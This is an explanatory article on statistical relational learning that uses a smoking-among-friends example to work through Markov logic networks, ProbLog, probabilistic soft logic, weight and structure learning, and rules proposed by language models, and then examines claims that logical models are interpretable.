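# Logic in learned probabilistic models and what it does for interpretability

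## Background on individuals, relations and probability

Statistical relational learning is a branch of machine learning that builds probabilistic models of individuals and the relations between them. An individual is any single object a model describes, such as a person, a scientific paper or a gene. Many of these models store what they have learned as logical formulas with numbers that express uncertainty. Because people can read formulas, researchers have often presented such models as easier to inspect and correct than models made only of numerical parameters. For this to hold, a reader has to be able to take a formula by itself, the formula has to keep its meaning in a larger population, its symbols have to refer to what their names suggest, and people have to understand what they read.

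### What a single row leaves out

Most machine learning methods start from one table, with a row for each case and the same columns in every row. They assume that the rows are independent samples from one population, as Mihalkova and Getoor (2013) explain in their survey *Lifted Graphical Models*. Teenage friends tend to have similar smoking habits, so their rows are not independent. Richardson and Domingos (2006) use smoking among friends to illustrate their method in *Markov logic networks*, and the example has become standard in the field. Here is a version with three people.

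| Person | Age | Friend | Smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 16 | Bob | yes |
| Bob | 16 | Anna | unknown |
| Chris | 16 | none | no |

Anyone guessing about Bob would look at his friend Anna. A method that takes each row separately cannot use Anna's information, because the entry "Anna" in Bob's row is only a label. Kersting, Natarajan and Poole (2011), in *Statistical Relational AI*, make the same point with a table of holiday resorts. The names in the table are meaningless, and the pattern worth learning (Joe likes resorts near sandy beaches) depends on the relations between the things they name. If an analyst deletes the Friend column, Bob's row contains only his age, which Anna and Chris share. If the analyst replaces the column with a count of friends, Bob gets a 1, but he would also get a 1 if his only friend were Chris, which would call for a different guess.

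Converting linked tables into one table is called flattening. It "typically involves a loss of information", according to *FactorBase* (2015), a paper on learning relational models inside a database. *RelShap* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions from relational data, lists several such losses, including the link from each row back to the records it came from.

How much information a flattened table loses, though, depends on its columns. A column for "number of friends who smoke" would supply the information needed for the guess about Bob. In *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning*, Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) report that flattening remains competitive with specialised relational models on real prediction tasks. They add that earlier comparisons put flattening at a disadvantage by using only a few raw columns from the individual's own table. In *Why Tabular Foundation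 Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave fixed-length summaries of the linked rows to models pre-trained for single tables. On six groups of benchmarks, these models beat the general-purpose models that other teams had designed for relational databases. So a flat table may be enough for anyone who only wants accurate predictions for one column.

The summary column cannot be filled in directly if Anna's habit is unknown too, because Bob's count of smoking friends then depends on the guess about Anna, and Anna's count depends on the guess about Bob. A model has to infer both habits together. The flat table also contains no general statements about friends that a person could read and dispute, but logic provides a language for writing them.

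### Predicates, groundings and possible worlds

First-order logic describes objects and relations, using constants and predicates as its basic symbols. A constant names one individual, here Anna, Bob or Chris. A predicate stands for a property of individuals or a relation between them. For example, Smokes(x) means that x smokes, and Friends(x, y) means that x is a friend of y. The letters x and y are logical variables, which stand for unspecified individuals. The textbook section *From Relations to Features and Random Variables* warns readers not to confuse them with the random variables of probability theory, which are unrelated despite the shared name.

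Connectives and quantifiers combine these pieces into formulas. The sign ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then", with the convention that an if-then formula counts as true whenever its if-part is false. The quantifier ∀ means "for every individual", and ∃ means "for at least one individual". With these signs one line can express the idea that smokers' friends take up smoking:

∀x ∀y  Friends(x, y) ∧ Smokes(x) ⇒ Smokes(y)

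In English, the formula means that anyone who has a friend who smokes also smokes. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023) builds up to it from a version about only Alice and Bob, using quantifiers to extend it to every pair of people.

A ground atom is a predicate applied to named individuals, and it is either true or false. Three people give three Smokes atoms. They give nine Friends atoms, because any of the three can fill either place. Friends(Anna, Bob) and Friends(Bob, Anna) are separate atoms, since nothing so far makes friendship mutual, and even the odd-looking Friends(Anna, Anna) counts. That makes twelve ground atoms. A grounding of a formula is a copy in which a particular individual has replaced each variable, such as

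Friends(Anna, Bob) ∧ Smokes(Anna) ⇒ Smokes(Bob)

The smoking formula has nine groundings. Three of them are trivial because they use the same person for both variables, as in "if Anna smokes, Anna smokes".

A possible world assigns true or false to every ground atom. Twelve atoms with two values each give 2¹² = 4,096 possible worlds. In one world, Anna and Bob both smoke, each is a friend of the other, and the remaining eight atoms are false. This is the table above with Bob's entry filled in as "yes". Richardson and Domingos explicitly assume that different names refer to different individuals and that no individuals exist beyond the named ones, and the count relies on both conventions.

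The number of worlds grows very fast with the domain size, which is the number of individuals the model covers. With n people there are n + n² ground atoms. Ten people give 110 atoms and more than 10³³ worlds, while the formula is still one line long. According to the review article *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in a logic without variables and quantifiers.

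Each formula divides the worlds into those where it is true and those where it is false. A world violates the smoking formula exactly when some smoker is a friend of some non-smoker. If nobody smokes, or everybody does, the formula is true whatever the friendships are, so each of these two cases contributes 2⁹ = 512 worlds. In each of the six remaining combinations of smokers and non-smokers, two of the nine Friends atoms must be false for the formula to be true, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 worlds. The formula is therefore true in 2 × 512 + 6 × 128 = 1,792 worlds and false in the other 2,304.

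In pure logic, asserting the formula makes those 2,304 worlds impossible, so a single non-smoker with a smoking friend refutes the whole theory. Richardson and Domingos observe that formulas that are both informative and always true are very hard to find in most domains, and this is the main reason for adding probability.

### A probability for every world

A probability distribution over possible worlds assigns each world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the sum of the numbers of the worlds in which it is true. To account for new information, one discards the worlds that contradict it and rescales the remaining numbers so that they again add up to 1.

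If all 4,096 worlds are equally probable, Bob smokes with probability 1/2, and learning about Anna makes no difference. If the probability is instead spread evenly over only the 1,792 worlds that satisfy the smoking formula, Bob still smokes with probability 1/2 before we learn anything about Anna. Anna smokes in 896 of these worlds, and Bob also smokes in 640 of those 896, so learning that Anna smokes raises Bob's probability of smoking to 5/7, or about 0.71. It rises even if we know nothing about their friendships, because fewer patterns of friendship are compatible with only Anna smoking than with both of them smoking. If we also learn that Anna is a friend of Bob's, the probability becomes 1. The atoms are probabilistically dependent, meaning that information about one changes the probability of another. A more realistic model would leave some probability on the worlds that violate the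 formula.

Such a distribution is hard to write down in full. A full list for three people has 4,096 entries, and for ten people no computer could store it. Most useful distributions have a structure that makes the full list unnecessary. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) lists the probability of every possible world for four events: a burglary, an earthquake, and whether each of two neighbours hears an alarm. There are sixteen worlds, and the probabilities of the four with both a burglary and an earthquake add up to 0.005. But the four events in this example are independent, so all sixteen entries can be calculated by multiplication from four numbers, one for each event. The 0.005 is 0.1, the probability of a burglary, times 0.05, the probability of an earthquake.

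Complete independence is rare, and assuming it would rule out friends who influence each other. A graphical model assumes independence only between some variables. It represents each random variable as a node, draws edges between variables that affect each other directly, and stores numbers only for small groups of connected variables. A ground atom such as Smokes(Bob) can be a random variable with the values true and false.

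There are two main kinds of probabilistic graphical model. In a Bayesian network, the edges have a direction, and each node has a probability given the nodes that point to it. Koller, Friedman and colleagues give an example with five variables in *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*. Pneumonia and tuberculosis can each cause lung infiltrates, infiltrates may show up on an X-ray, and a sputum test can detect tuberculosis. Five true-or-false variables have 32 combinations, but this network needs only ten numbers: one for each disease, four for infiltrates (one for each combination of the diseases) and two for each test. It needs so few because it assumes that some variables are conditionally independent. For instance, once a doctor knows whether the patient has infiltrates, the X-ray adds no information about pneumonia.

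A Markov network has undirected edges, which suit mutual relations such as contact or friendship. In another example from Koller and colleagues, four patients may have tuberculosis, and an edge joins any two who have been in contact. Patient 1 has been in contact with Patients 2 and 3, and both of them have been in contact with Patient 4. Each patient contributes a factor of 100 if healthy and 0.2 if infected. Each contact contributes a factor of 2 if both patients are healthy, 1 if both are infected and 0.5 if they differ. Multiplying all the factors gives a score for each world, and dividing that score by the sum of all the scores gives the world's probability. The world in which only Patients 1 and 2 are infected scores 200. Patients 1 and 4 have not been in contact, and the world in which only they are infected scores 25, so it is one eighth as probable. Koller and colleagues caution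 that the factors are not the probabilities of any patient's state.

### Joining logic programs, graphical models and neural networks

The tuberculosis network covers four particular patients. Adding a fifth requires a new graph, even though the underlying idea (contacts tend to share their infection status) has not changed. *Unifying Logic and Probability* describes how developers of Bayesian networks ran into this problem soon after the networks appeared, and at first worked around it with ordinary program loops that generated the repeated parts. They lacked a way to state the pattern once, for individuals that nobody had listed yet. According to the textbook chapter *Relational Learning and Probabilistic Reasoning*, one advantage of relational models is that people can build them before they know the individuals.

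Philosophers and mathematicians from Leibniz and Boole to Carnap tried to combine logic with probability, mostly by attaching probabilities to sentences. Haim Gaifman extended the idea to first-order logic, and Joseph Halpern and Fahiem Bacchus later developed it within AI. Their languages were expressive, but a set of such sentences seldom determines a single probability distribution. In an example from Belle, it is certain that Alice or Carol smokes, but the probability that Alice smokes could still be almost anything.

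Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, sort most of the later approaches into two families by their starting point. The first began with logic programming, in which a program consists of if-then rules, and with inductive logic programming, which searches databases for such rules. In the 1990s, David Poole and Taisuke Sato added chance to logic programs. Their work led to probabilistic logic programs, in which some facts or rules hold with a stated probability. The second family began with graphical models and gave them a relational language. Its best-known product is the Markov logic network, a set of formulas with numerical weights that defines a probability for every possible world. The two families overlapped from early on. *Bayesian Logic Programs*, for example, proposes merging logic programs with Bayesian networks and compares the proposal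 with four closely related approaches. All this work is commonly called statistical relational learning, though some authors prefer "statistical relational AI".

Neurosymbolic AI, which combines logic with neural networks, has its own early history, and Marra and colleagues find it surprising how little contact the two communities have had. An early system called KBANN turned a set of if-then rules into the layers of a neural network and added spare units for rules still to be learned. Later systems mainly use logic in one of two ways. Some use it to fix the structure of the computation, as KBANN did, and others use formulas during training to penalise outputs that violate them. Neural networks also let a model start from raw data. In DeepProbLog, for example, a network takes an image and computes the probability that a predicate, called a neural predicate, holds of it, and the logical rules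 then use that probability.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Researchers apply the word "interpretable" to three different properties of such models. Suppose that a model gives Bob an 80 percent chance of smoking.

The word can mean that a person can read the model's content: its formulas, its numbers, and what they jointly imply about friends and smoking in general. This is close to what Kersting and colleagues call understandability, one of their aims for a representation language. They ask whether someone can understand what has been learned.

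It can also mean being able to explain a single prediction. An explanation of Bob's 80 percent would give the facts and formulas behind the figure, perhaps Anna's smoking and her friendship with Bob, and could omit the rest of the model. Kersting and colleagues raise this separately, saying that systems that advise on life-or-death decisions must be able to explain or justify their recommendations to the people who are legally responsible. Belle mentions a more demanding variant, in which the explanation takes account of what a particular user already believes.

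Finally, "interpretable" can mean that readers measurably understand the model. An experimenter shows people the model or an explanation and scores how well they do a task, such as predicting how Bob's 80 percent will change if Anna quits, or noticing a formula that someone has entered backwards. The result applies only to the readers and task tested, so the same formula could count as interpretable for logicians but not for doctors.

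## How one formula states a dependency for every individual

A modeller can keep a formula that has exceptions, such as the one about smokers and their friends, by attaching a number to it and choosing a procedure that turns formulas and numbers into probabilities. Markov logic networks, probabilistic logic programs and probabilistic soft logic use different procedures, so the same number attached to the same formula means something different in each, and readers can't interpret it without knowing the procedure.

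### Markov logic networks

As Richardson and Domingos define it, a Markov logic network is a set of pairs, each consisting of a formula Fᵢ and a real number wᵢ, its weight. Together with a list of individuals, the pairs give every possible world x the probability

P(x) = exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) ) / Z

where nᵢ(x) is the number of groundings of Fᵢ that are true in x. To apply the definition, one counts the true groundings of each formula, multiplies each count by the formula's weight, adds up the products and takes the exponential. The result is the world's score. Z, the partition function, is the sum of the scores of all possible worlds, as in the earlier tuberculosis example. The definition has not changed since 2006. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), for example, applies it to recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data.

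All groundings of a formula share its weight, so the formula works as a template. The smoking formula produces a Markov network with nine weighted groundings for three people, and one with a hundred million for ten thousand people. Adding a person only requires adding a name to the list of people, and the written model stays the same.

Each true grounding multiplies a world's score by the exponential of the weight, so each exception makes a world less probable. One example from Richardson and Domingos is the formula that people without friends smoke, which has a weight of 2.3. Since e^2.3 is about 10, each friendless non-smoker makes a world about ten times less probable, other things being equal. They contrast this with an earlier proposal by Paskin, in which a world with one exception to a general rule was as improbable as a world where the rule failed for everyone.

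### Two friends, worked in full

Suppose that Anna and Bob are friends of each other, and that the model contains one formula, with weight 1.2:

Smokes(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) ⇒ Smokes(y)

With two people, the formula has four groundings. The two that use the same person twice are always true, and the other two concern Anna's effect on Bob and Bob's effect on Anna. Because the friendships are known, only four worlds remain to compare.

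| Anna | Bob | True groundings | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smokes | smokes | 4 | e^4.8 ≈ 121.5 | 0.384 |
| does not | does not | 4 | e^4.8 ≈ 121.5 | 0.384 |
| smokes | does not | 3 | e^3.6 ≈ 36.6 | 0.116 |
| does not | smokes | 3 | e^3.6 ≈ 36.6 | 0.116 |

The four scores add up to Z ≈ 316.2. Before we know anything about Anna, Bob smokes with probability 1/2. If we learn that Anna smokes, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability that Bob smokes rises to 121.5 / (121.5 + 36.6) = 0.769.

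In this small model, the probability that Bob smokes, given that Anna does, is 1 / (1 + e^−w), where w is the formula's weight. A weight of 0 gives 0.5, so Anna's habit carries no information about Bob's. A weight of −1.2 gives 0.231, so friends would tend to differ. The weight is the logarithm of the odds, so a weight of 1.2 makes Bob e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as likely to smoke as not. The weight converts to a probability this way because nothing else in the model involves smoking. When several formulas share atoms, a weight no longer corresponds to one probability.

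The dependency in the network has no direction, although the formula's wording suggests that smoking spreads from one person to another. If we learn that Anna does not smoke, the probability that Bob does not smoke also rises to 0.769, by the same calculation.

As the weight grows, the mixed cases become less probable. With a weight of 5, Bob smokes with probability 0.993 given that Anna does, and this probability tends to 1 as the weight tends to infinity. Richardson and Domingos prove a general result for any set of formulas that can all be true together. If the weights are equal and tend to infinity, the probability of every world that violates a formula tends to 0, and the remaining worlds become equally probable. Ordinary logic is therefore a limiting case of Markov logic. The earlier three-person calculation, which gave Bob a probability of 5/7, was the case of infinite weight. Modellers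 can also combine hard constraints with soft formulas, for instance by requiring friendship to be mutual while leaving the smoking formula soft.

The exponential form can be used without readable formulas. A neural Markov logic network, as *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026) defines it, replaces the counts of true groundings with scores that neural networks compute from the whole world. It still defines a probability for every possible world, but it has no readable formula like the one about friends and smoking.

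### Probabilistic logic programs

A probabilistic logic program assigns probabilities to facts, while its rules hold without exception. In ProbLog, a widely used language of this kind, a probabilistic fact is a ground atom with a probability, and these facts are independent of one another. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2014) describe how a program defines its distribution in *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas*. Each probabilistic fact is either included or excluded. A complete set of these decisions is called a total choice, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the separate decisions. Everything that follows from the included facts under the rules is true, and everything else is false. The probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of the total choices that make it true.

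Their smoking program has two causes of smoking. People may start because of stress, or a friend who smokes may influence them. For Anna and Bob it looks like this:

```
0.38::stress(anna).           0.38::stress(bob).
0.509::influences(anna,bob).  0.509::influences(bob,anna).

smokes(X) :- stress(X).
smokes(X) :- smokes(Y), influences(Y,X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables. Fierens and colleagues use the probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, but the values 0.38 and 0.509 make the program match the Markov logic network above.

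The four probabilistic facts give sixteen total choices. Nobody smokes if neither person is under stress, whatever the influences are, and this has probability 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384. Anna alone smokes if she is under stress, Bob is not, and she does not influence him, which has probability 0.38 × 0.62 × 0.491 = 0.116. The probability that Bob alone smokes is the same. Both smoke in all the remaining choices, which have a total probability of 0.384.

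| | Markov logic, weight 1.2 | Program with 0.38 and 0.509 | Program with 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both smoke | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.136 |
| Neither smokes | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.640 |
| Only Anna smokes | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Only Bob smokes | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
| Bob smokes, given that Anna does | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.548 |

The first two models give the same probabilities for who smokes in this pair, but they contain different numbers. The weight of 1.2 measures how much the model raises the probability of worlds in which the formula holds. The 0.509 is the probability that Anna's smoking, if she smokes, is enough to make Bob smoke. It is easier to put into words than 1.2, but a reader could still mistake it for the probability that Bob smokes given that Anna does. That probability is higher, at 0.769, because Bob may also smoke from stress and Anna may be smoking under his influence.

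The rules also have a direction, which allows a causal reading. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) extends an account of interventions in logic programs to ProbLog. If someone makes Anna smoke, regardless of stress or friends, Bob smokes if he is under stress or if she influences him, which has probability 1 − 0.62 × 0.491 = 0.696. This is lower than 0.769 because forcing Anna to smoke gives no evidence about Bob. The undirected Markov network does not distinguish between observing Anna's smoking and causing it.

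The two languages also differ in how they treat rules that refer back to themselves. Suppose that neither friend is under stress but each would influence the other. In the program neither smokes, because a derivation cannot be circular. Fierens and colleagues point out that an ordinary "if and only if" formula made from the two rules would also permit a world where each smokes only because the other does. Because it excludes circular derivations, a logic program can define a relation such as "connected by a chain of friends" for any number of people. First-order logic cannot express this in general, and Markov logic inherits the limitation.

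Once the individuals are fixed, every ProbLog program has an equivalent Markov logic network. Fierens and colleagues construct it by turning the rules into one hard formula and giving each fact of probability p a weight of ln(p) when it is true and ln(1 − p) when it is false. Lee and Wang's language LP^MLN can express both probabilities and weights. It attaches weights in the style of Markov logic to the rules of a logic program, and *Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (2026) shows that it properly generalises ProbLog.

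### Degrees of truth in probabilistic soft logic

Probabilistic soft logic keeps weighted formulas but lets a ground atom take any truth value between 0 and 1. It computes the value of "a and b" as max(0, a + b − 1). A grounding of an if-then formula receives a penalty when its if-part has a higher value than its then-part. The penalty is the weight times the difference, or in some models the weight times the square of the difference. The lower the total penalty of an assignment of truth values, the more probable the model makes it, again through an exponential. Suppose that Smokes(Anna) has the value 0.9, both friendships have the value 1, and the weight is 1.2. If Smokes(Bob) is 0.6, the grounding from Anna to Bob has a penalty of 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the grounding from Bob to Anna has none. The total falls to zero when Bob's value reaches 0.9 and rises again beyond that, because Bob's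 value then exceeds Anna's. The total penalty is convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. Most probable world inference, which looks for the assignment with the lowest total penalty, is therefore feasible even for very large models. However, the 0.9 is a degree of truth, not the probability that Bob smokes, and it may be unclear what a degree of truth means for a yes-or-no property such as smoking.

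### Fitting the numbers to data

To learn the weights of a Markov logic network from a database, one looks for the weights that make the database most probable. Richardson and Domingos show that the slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the data's probability) with respect to the weight wᵢ is

nᵢ(data) − expected value of nᵢ under the current model

The learner raises a formula's weight if the data contain more true groundings of the formula than expected under the model, and lowers the weight if they contain fewer. It stops when the observed and expected counts agree. Because the log-likelihood is concave, the learner can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the global one.

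If 77 of 100 separate pairs of mutual friends have matching habits, the data contain 177 true groundings of the smoking formula, leaving aside the trivial ones, because each matching pair contributes two and each mixed pair one. With a weight of 0, the model's expected count is 150, so the weight has to rise. At 1.2 the expected count is 176.9, and learning gives a final weight of about 1.21. In a model this simple, the learned weight encodes the share of pairs that match, here 77 percent.

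The expected count is hard to compute for real databases because it depends on all possible worlds. Richardson and Domingos first tried to estimate it by random sampling. The sampling had not converged after 24 hours, and they estimated that full training would take between 20 and 400 days. They then switched to the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each ground atom's probability given the true values of all its neighbours in the network. Training then took about 15 minutes.

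Richardson and Domingos tested the method on a database about their own computer science department, with 2,707 constants and 3,380 true ground atoms. Four members of the department, who had not seen the database, wrote 96 formulas. One was that if a student is an author of a paper, so is the student's adviser. Some of the formulas contradicted one another, which would make a purely logical theory useless, since anything follows from a contradiction. The task was to predict who advises whom in one research area after training on the other four. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one. The formulas scored 0.215 with learned weights and 0.059 without weights, while two standard probabilistic methods that worked from flattened data scored 0.054 and 0.015. Even the best score is low, and Richardson and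 Domingos attribute much of the loss of precision to gaps in the database.

Learning the probabilities in a ProbLog program can be much simpler. If the data include the truth value of every probabilistic fact, the best estimate for a fact is the fraction of cases in which it is true. But nobody records whether Anna influenced Bob, so Fierens and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filling in the missing values and updating the estimates. In the program with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, if Anna and Bob are friends and both smoke, Anna's influence on Bob is present with probability 0.547, so the pair counts as 0.547 of a case of influence in the next update. Each round never makes the observed data less probable. The learned probability, 0.3 or 0.509, describes an event that no one has observed, and it depends on the assumption that stress and influence are the only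 causes of smoking.

### Searching for the formulas

In the university experiment, volunteers wrote the formulas. Richardson and Domingos also tried rules from CLAUDIEN, an inductive logic programming system. With learned weights, these rules scored only 0.035, and adding them to the volunteers' formulas lowered the score from 0.215 to 0.152. Later methods score candidate formulas by what they contribute to the probabilistic model. *Scalable Structure Learning for Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2018) describes the general problem, structure learning, as finding the formulas and weights that make the data most probable, with a penalty for complexity. Most learners alternate between generating candidate formulas and scoring them.

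The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so much depends on how a learner generates candidates. Many early systems started from an empty formula and added the atom that helped most at each step, which can miss atoms that are useful only in combination. *Learning Markov Logic Network Structure via Hypergraph Lifting* (Kok and Domingos, 2009) presents LHL, an algorithm that takes candidates from patterns in the data. LHL first groups individuals that have similar relations. In a university database, the groups may correspond to professors, students and courses, although the algorithm receives no such labels. It then follows chains of relations between groups: a professor advises a student, the student assists in a course, and the professor teaches that course. Replacing the groups with variables turns the chain into a candidate formula, and the algorithm also tries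 versions with some of the atoms negated. It scores each candidate by the pseudo-likelihood, minus a penalty for length, and drops any candidate that scores worse than a shorter formula it contains. It then adds the remaining candidates to the model one at a time, refits the weights, and keeps a formula only if the whole model improves.

Kok and Domingos compared LHL with two earlier learners, BUSL and MSL, on data about films (IMDB), the same university department (UW-CSE) and citations of computer science papers (Cora). The learners predicted ground atoms in a part of the data held out from training. The last three columns give the area under the precision-recall curve.

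| Data | Constants | True ground atoms | LHL | BUSL | MSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 316 | 1,224 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| UW-CSE | 929 | 2,112 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Cora | 3,079 | 42,558 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

LHL was the most accurate on all three datasets, though only by a small margin on the university data. It was slower than the other two methods on the film data and faster than both on the citations, where it took about 15 hours. When Kok and Domingos removed the grouping step, accuracy on the citations rose to 0.91, but the computation took the equivalent of 247 days. In *Principled and Efficient Motif Finding for Structure Learning of Lifted Graphical Models*, Feldstein, Phillips and Tsamoura (2023) improved on other structure learners by up to 6 percent in accuracy and up to 80 percent in running time.

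LHL gives better scores to formulas that fit the data and are short. Shortness probably helps a reader, but the score doesn't measure whether a person would understand a formula or find it plausible.

### Rules from language models

Language models can also propose candidate rules, since they were trained on a great deal of text about how people, papers and films relate to one another. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rules and used Prolog, a logic programming system, to test them against positive and negative examples. When a rule failed, the language model received a description of the failure with some counterexamples and tried again. With each of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), the system solved all 30 tasks from a standard benchmark. It needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, against 6.8 for Popper, a conventional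 rule learner that also solved every task. Popper was faster, taking 82 seconds per task, while the language model system took at least 334.

A language model might guess a rule from the predicate names rather than learn it from the examples. To check this, Benterki and colleagues replaced every predicate name with a meaningless identifier. All three models still solved every task, in 1.9 to 2.6 rounds, so the names helped but were not necessary. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) reports a less favourable result with older models and with images in place of the constants. OpenAI's o3 found the general rule for odd numbers when given the real predicate names, but only listed the known examples when the names were random strings. Either the harder input or the weaker model could explain the difference between the two studies.

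A rule can also pass every test and still be wrong. On one program analysis task, GPT 5.4 Pro had a correct rule and then shortened it into an incorrect one. Prolog accepted the shorter rule because the task lacked the negative examples that would have exposed the error. The benchmark's examples also contain no noise, and the rules have no weights, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would handle exceptions like those in the smoking data.

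Language models can also work from a description instead of examples. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) had them translate written descriptions into constraints on a neural network's outputs, such as "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car can move forward". The formulas were often similar to ones experts had written, but their quality depended on how detailed the description was. When a system enforces constraints strictly, a formula that wrongly excludes a correct output prevents the system from ever predicting it, while a formula that is too permissive only lets some errors through. The researchers supplied the list of symbols and their meanings. The constraints are propositional, so they have no variables that range over individuals.

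*RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds weights to rules written in plain English. A language model writes the rules and judges whether each one counts for or against a label, or does not apply. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then fits a weight to each rule, and the weighted sum determines the prediction much as it does in Markov logic. In one task, predicting which of two tweets people will share more, the highest-weighted rule favoured a personal voice that conveys authenticity. Yang and colleagues also tried having the language model make the prediction itself from the rules and weights. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this was less accurate than the fitted sum on all six tasks, and on five of them it was also less accurate than giving the model the rules without the weights. So the model could write rules and apply them one by one, but it was poor at combining the numbers.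 RLIE treats each text, or pair of texts, as a separate case, so it has no counterpart to the smoking formula, in which one person's habit depends on another's. Its rules also have no fixed truth conditions, because a language model decides whether a given tweet "conveys authenticity".

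## Why symbolic structure is said to make a model interpretable

A logical formula, unlike a rule in plain English, has exact truth conditions, so anyone who knows the notation can work out in which possible worlds it is true. Researchers who present logical models as interpretable usually begin with this property and argue roughly as follows:

1. A formal statement has a fixed meaning.
2. One formula with variables can replace a very large number of separate parameters.
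3. The predicates have names that users already know, such as Smokes and Friends.
4. People can check statements by proof, and can add or remove them without rebuilding the rest of the system.

If all this is right, people can read, verify and correct the model. Most of these points appear in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto by specialists in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores information as explicit symbolic statements. The manifesto adds that such a system can in principle justify a conclusion by listing the steps that led to it.

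### From the advice taker to explainable AI

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the advice taker, a program that would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language and act on them. He expected people to improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of how the program worked or what information it already had. He contrasted this with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position. McCarthy thought that no existing method of this kind could discover an abstract principle of the game. He believed that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

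McCarthy compared declarative sentences, which describe a situation, with the imperative instructions of an ordinary program. Instructions run faster and don't rely on the machine having previous knowledge. Declarative sentences have logical consequences beyond what they state, and they can draw on what the machine already knows. Their meaning also depends less on their order, and their effect depends less on the state of the system. McCarthy claimed only that this dependence is smaller, which leaves open that a new sentence could have different effects in different theories.

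Belle (2017), in *Logic meets Probability*, treats the reasons for telling a machine things in logic as reasons for reading its contents in logic too, since outside observers can scrutinise and understand the same sentences. He names three advantages of formal languages. Scrutiny means examining a system's internal properties, either with verification software or by questioning the system in a dialogue. Augmentation means adding new knowledge, such as a formula that makes friendship mutual. Abstraction means describing decisions with higher-level concepts. For example, a modeller could define Exposed(x) to mean that x has a friend who smokes, and then explain a prediction by saying that Bob is exposed.

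### Rigid, brittle and discrete

Belle argues that logic can represent uncertain knowledge, which critics have long doubted. By his account, they consider logic rigid because every sentence is either true or false, brittle because a sentence in the theory has to hold in every possible world, and too discrete for measurement errors, such as a thermometer's, which vary continuously. He replies that they have confused the language with what it describes. The language is "rigid and discrete, but its worlds certainly need not be". A weighted formula, for instance, can be false in some worlds without making them impossible. For continuous quantities, Belle attaches weights to inequalities. A weight of 0.1 on −5 ≤ x ≤ 5, for example, can mean that a thermometer's error x has a constant probability density of 0.1 between −5 and 5 degrees.

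Logical languages can express uncertainty, but adding numbers may make them harder for people to read. Belle quotes two objections to numerical probabilities that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. They found it unclear how to attach probabilities to statements with quantifiers in a way that matches how strongly people believe them, and they thought the information needed to assign the probabilities was not ordinarily available.

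A rule can be very reliable in individual cases even though the statement that it holds in every case is almost certainly false. Suppose a rule about friends holds for each of 1,000 pairs with probability 0.99, independently. The probability that it holds for every pair is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Markov logic avoids this mismatch by applying the rule's weight separately to each grounding (here, each pair).

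Missing information is harder to deal with. A learner can estimate weights only where it has data. Belle, in *On the relevance of logic for AI*, takes the point of the 1969 objection to be that nobody should have to put a number on every formula. Someone may know only that a probability is at most 0.6, for example. Markov logic and ProbLog do not let a modeller leave a probability open in this way, because each model defines a single distribution. Readers therefore see a definite number even where the modeller knew nothing. If a Markov logic network contains no formula about smoking, Bob smokes with probability 1/2. A model based on a survey in which exactly half of the people smoked could give the same probability, and a reader cannot tell from the number which situation applies.

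### How much one statement means by itself

In pure logic, a formula has a meaning of its own. With three people, the smoking formula is true in 1,792 of the 4,096 possible worlds, whatever other formulas the theory contains. But readers usually want to know what a theory implies about someone, and this depends on the whole theory. In his 2023 survey, Belle distinguishes explicit knowledge, which an expert might write down directly, from implicit knowledge, which is not written down but follows from the explicit knowledge by reasoning.

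Context matters even more in a logic program, where anything that does not follow from the program counts as false. The earlier ProbLog program used the probabilities 0.38 for stress and 0.509 for influence. If it contained only the rule that stress makes people smoke, Bob would smoke with probability 0.38, and a person without stress would certainly not smoke. Adding the rule about influence raises Bob's probability to 0.50, and it no longer follows that a person without stress does not smoke. The stress rule still has the same wording, but it no longer describes the only cause of smoking. In a Markov logic network, too, the effect of one formula's weight can depend on the other formulas.

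Proof can show what a theory implies. Suppose a theory includes the rule that friends of smokers always smoke. If Anna smokes, Bob is her friend and Chris is Bob's friend, then Bob smokes, and therefore Chris smokes. The same two steps prove that a friend of a friend of a smoker smokes in every population, which no set of test cases could establish. The proof can also expose a mistake, because someone who accepted the rule at first may find this consequence absurd.

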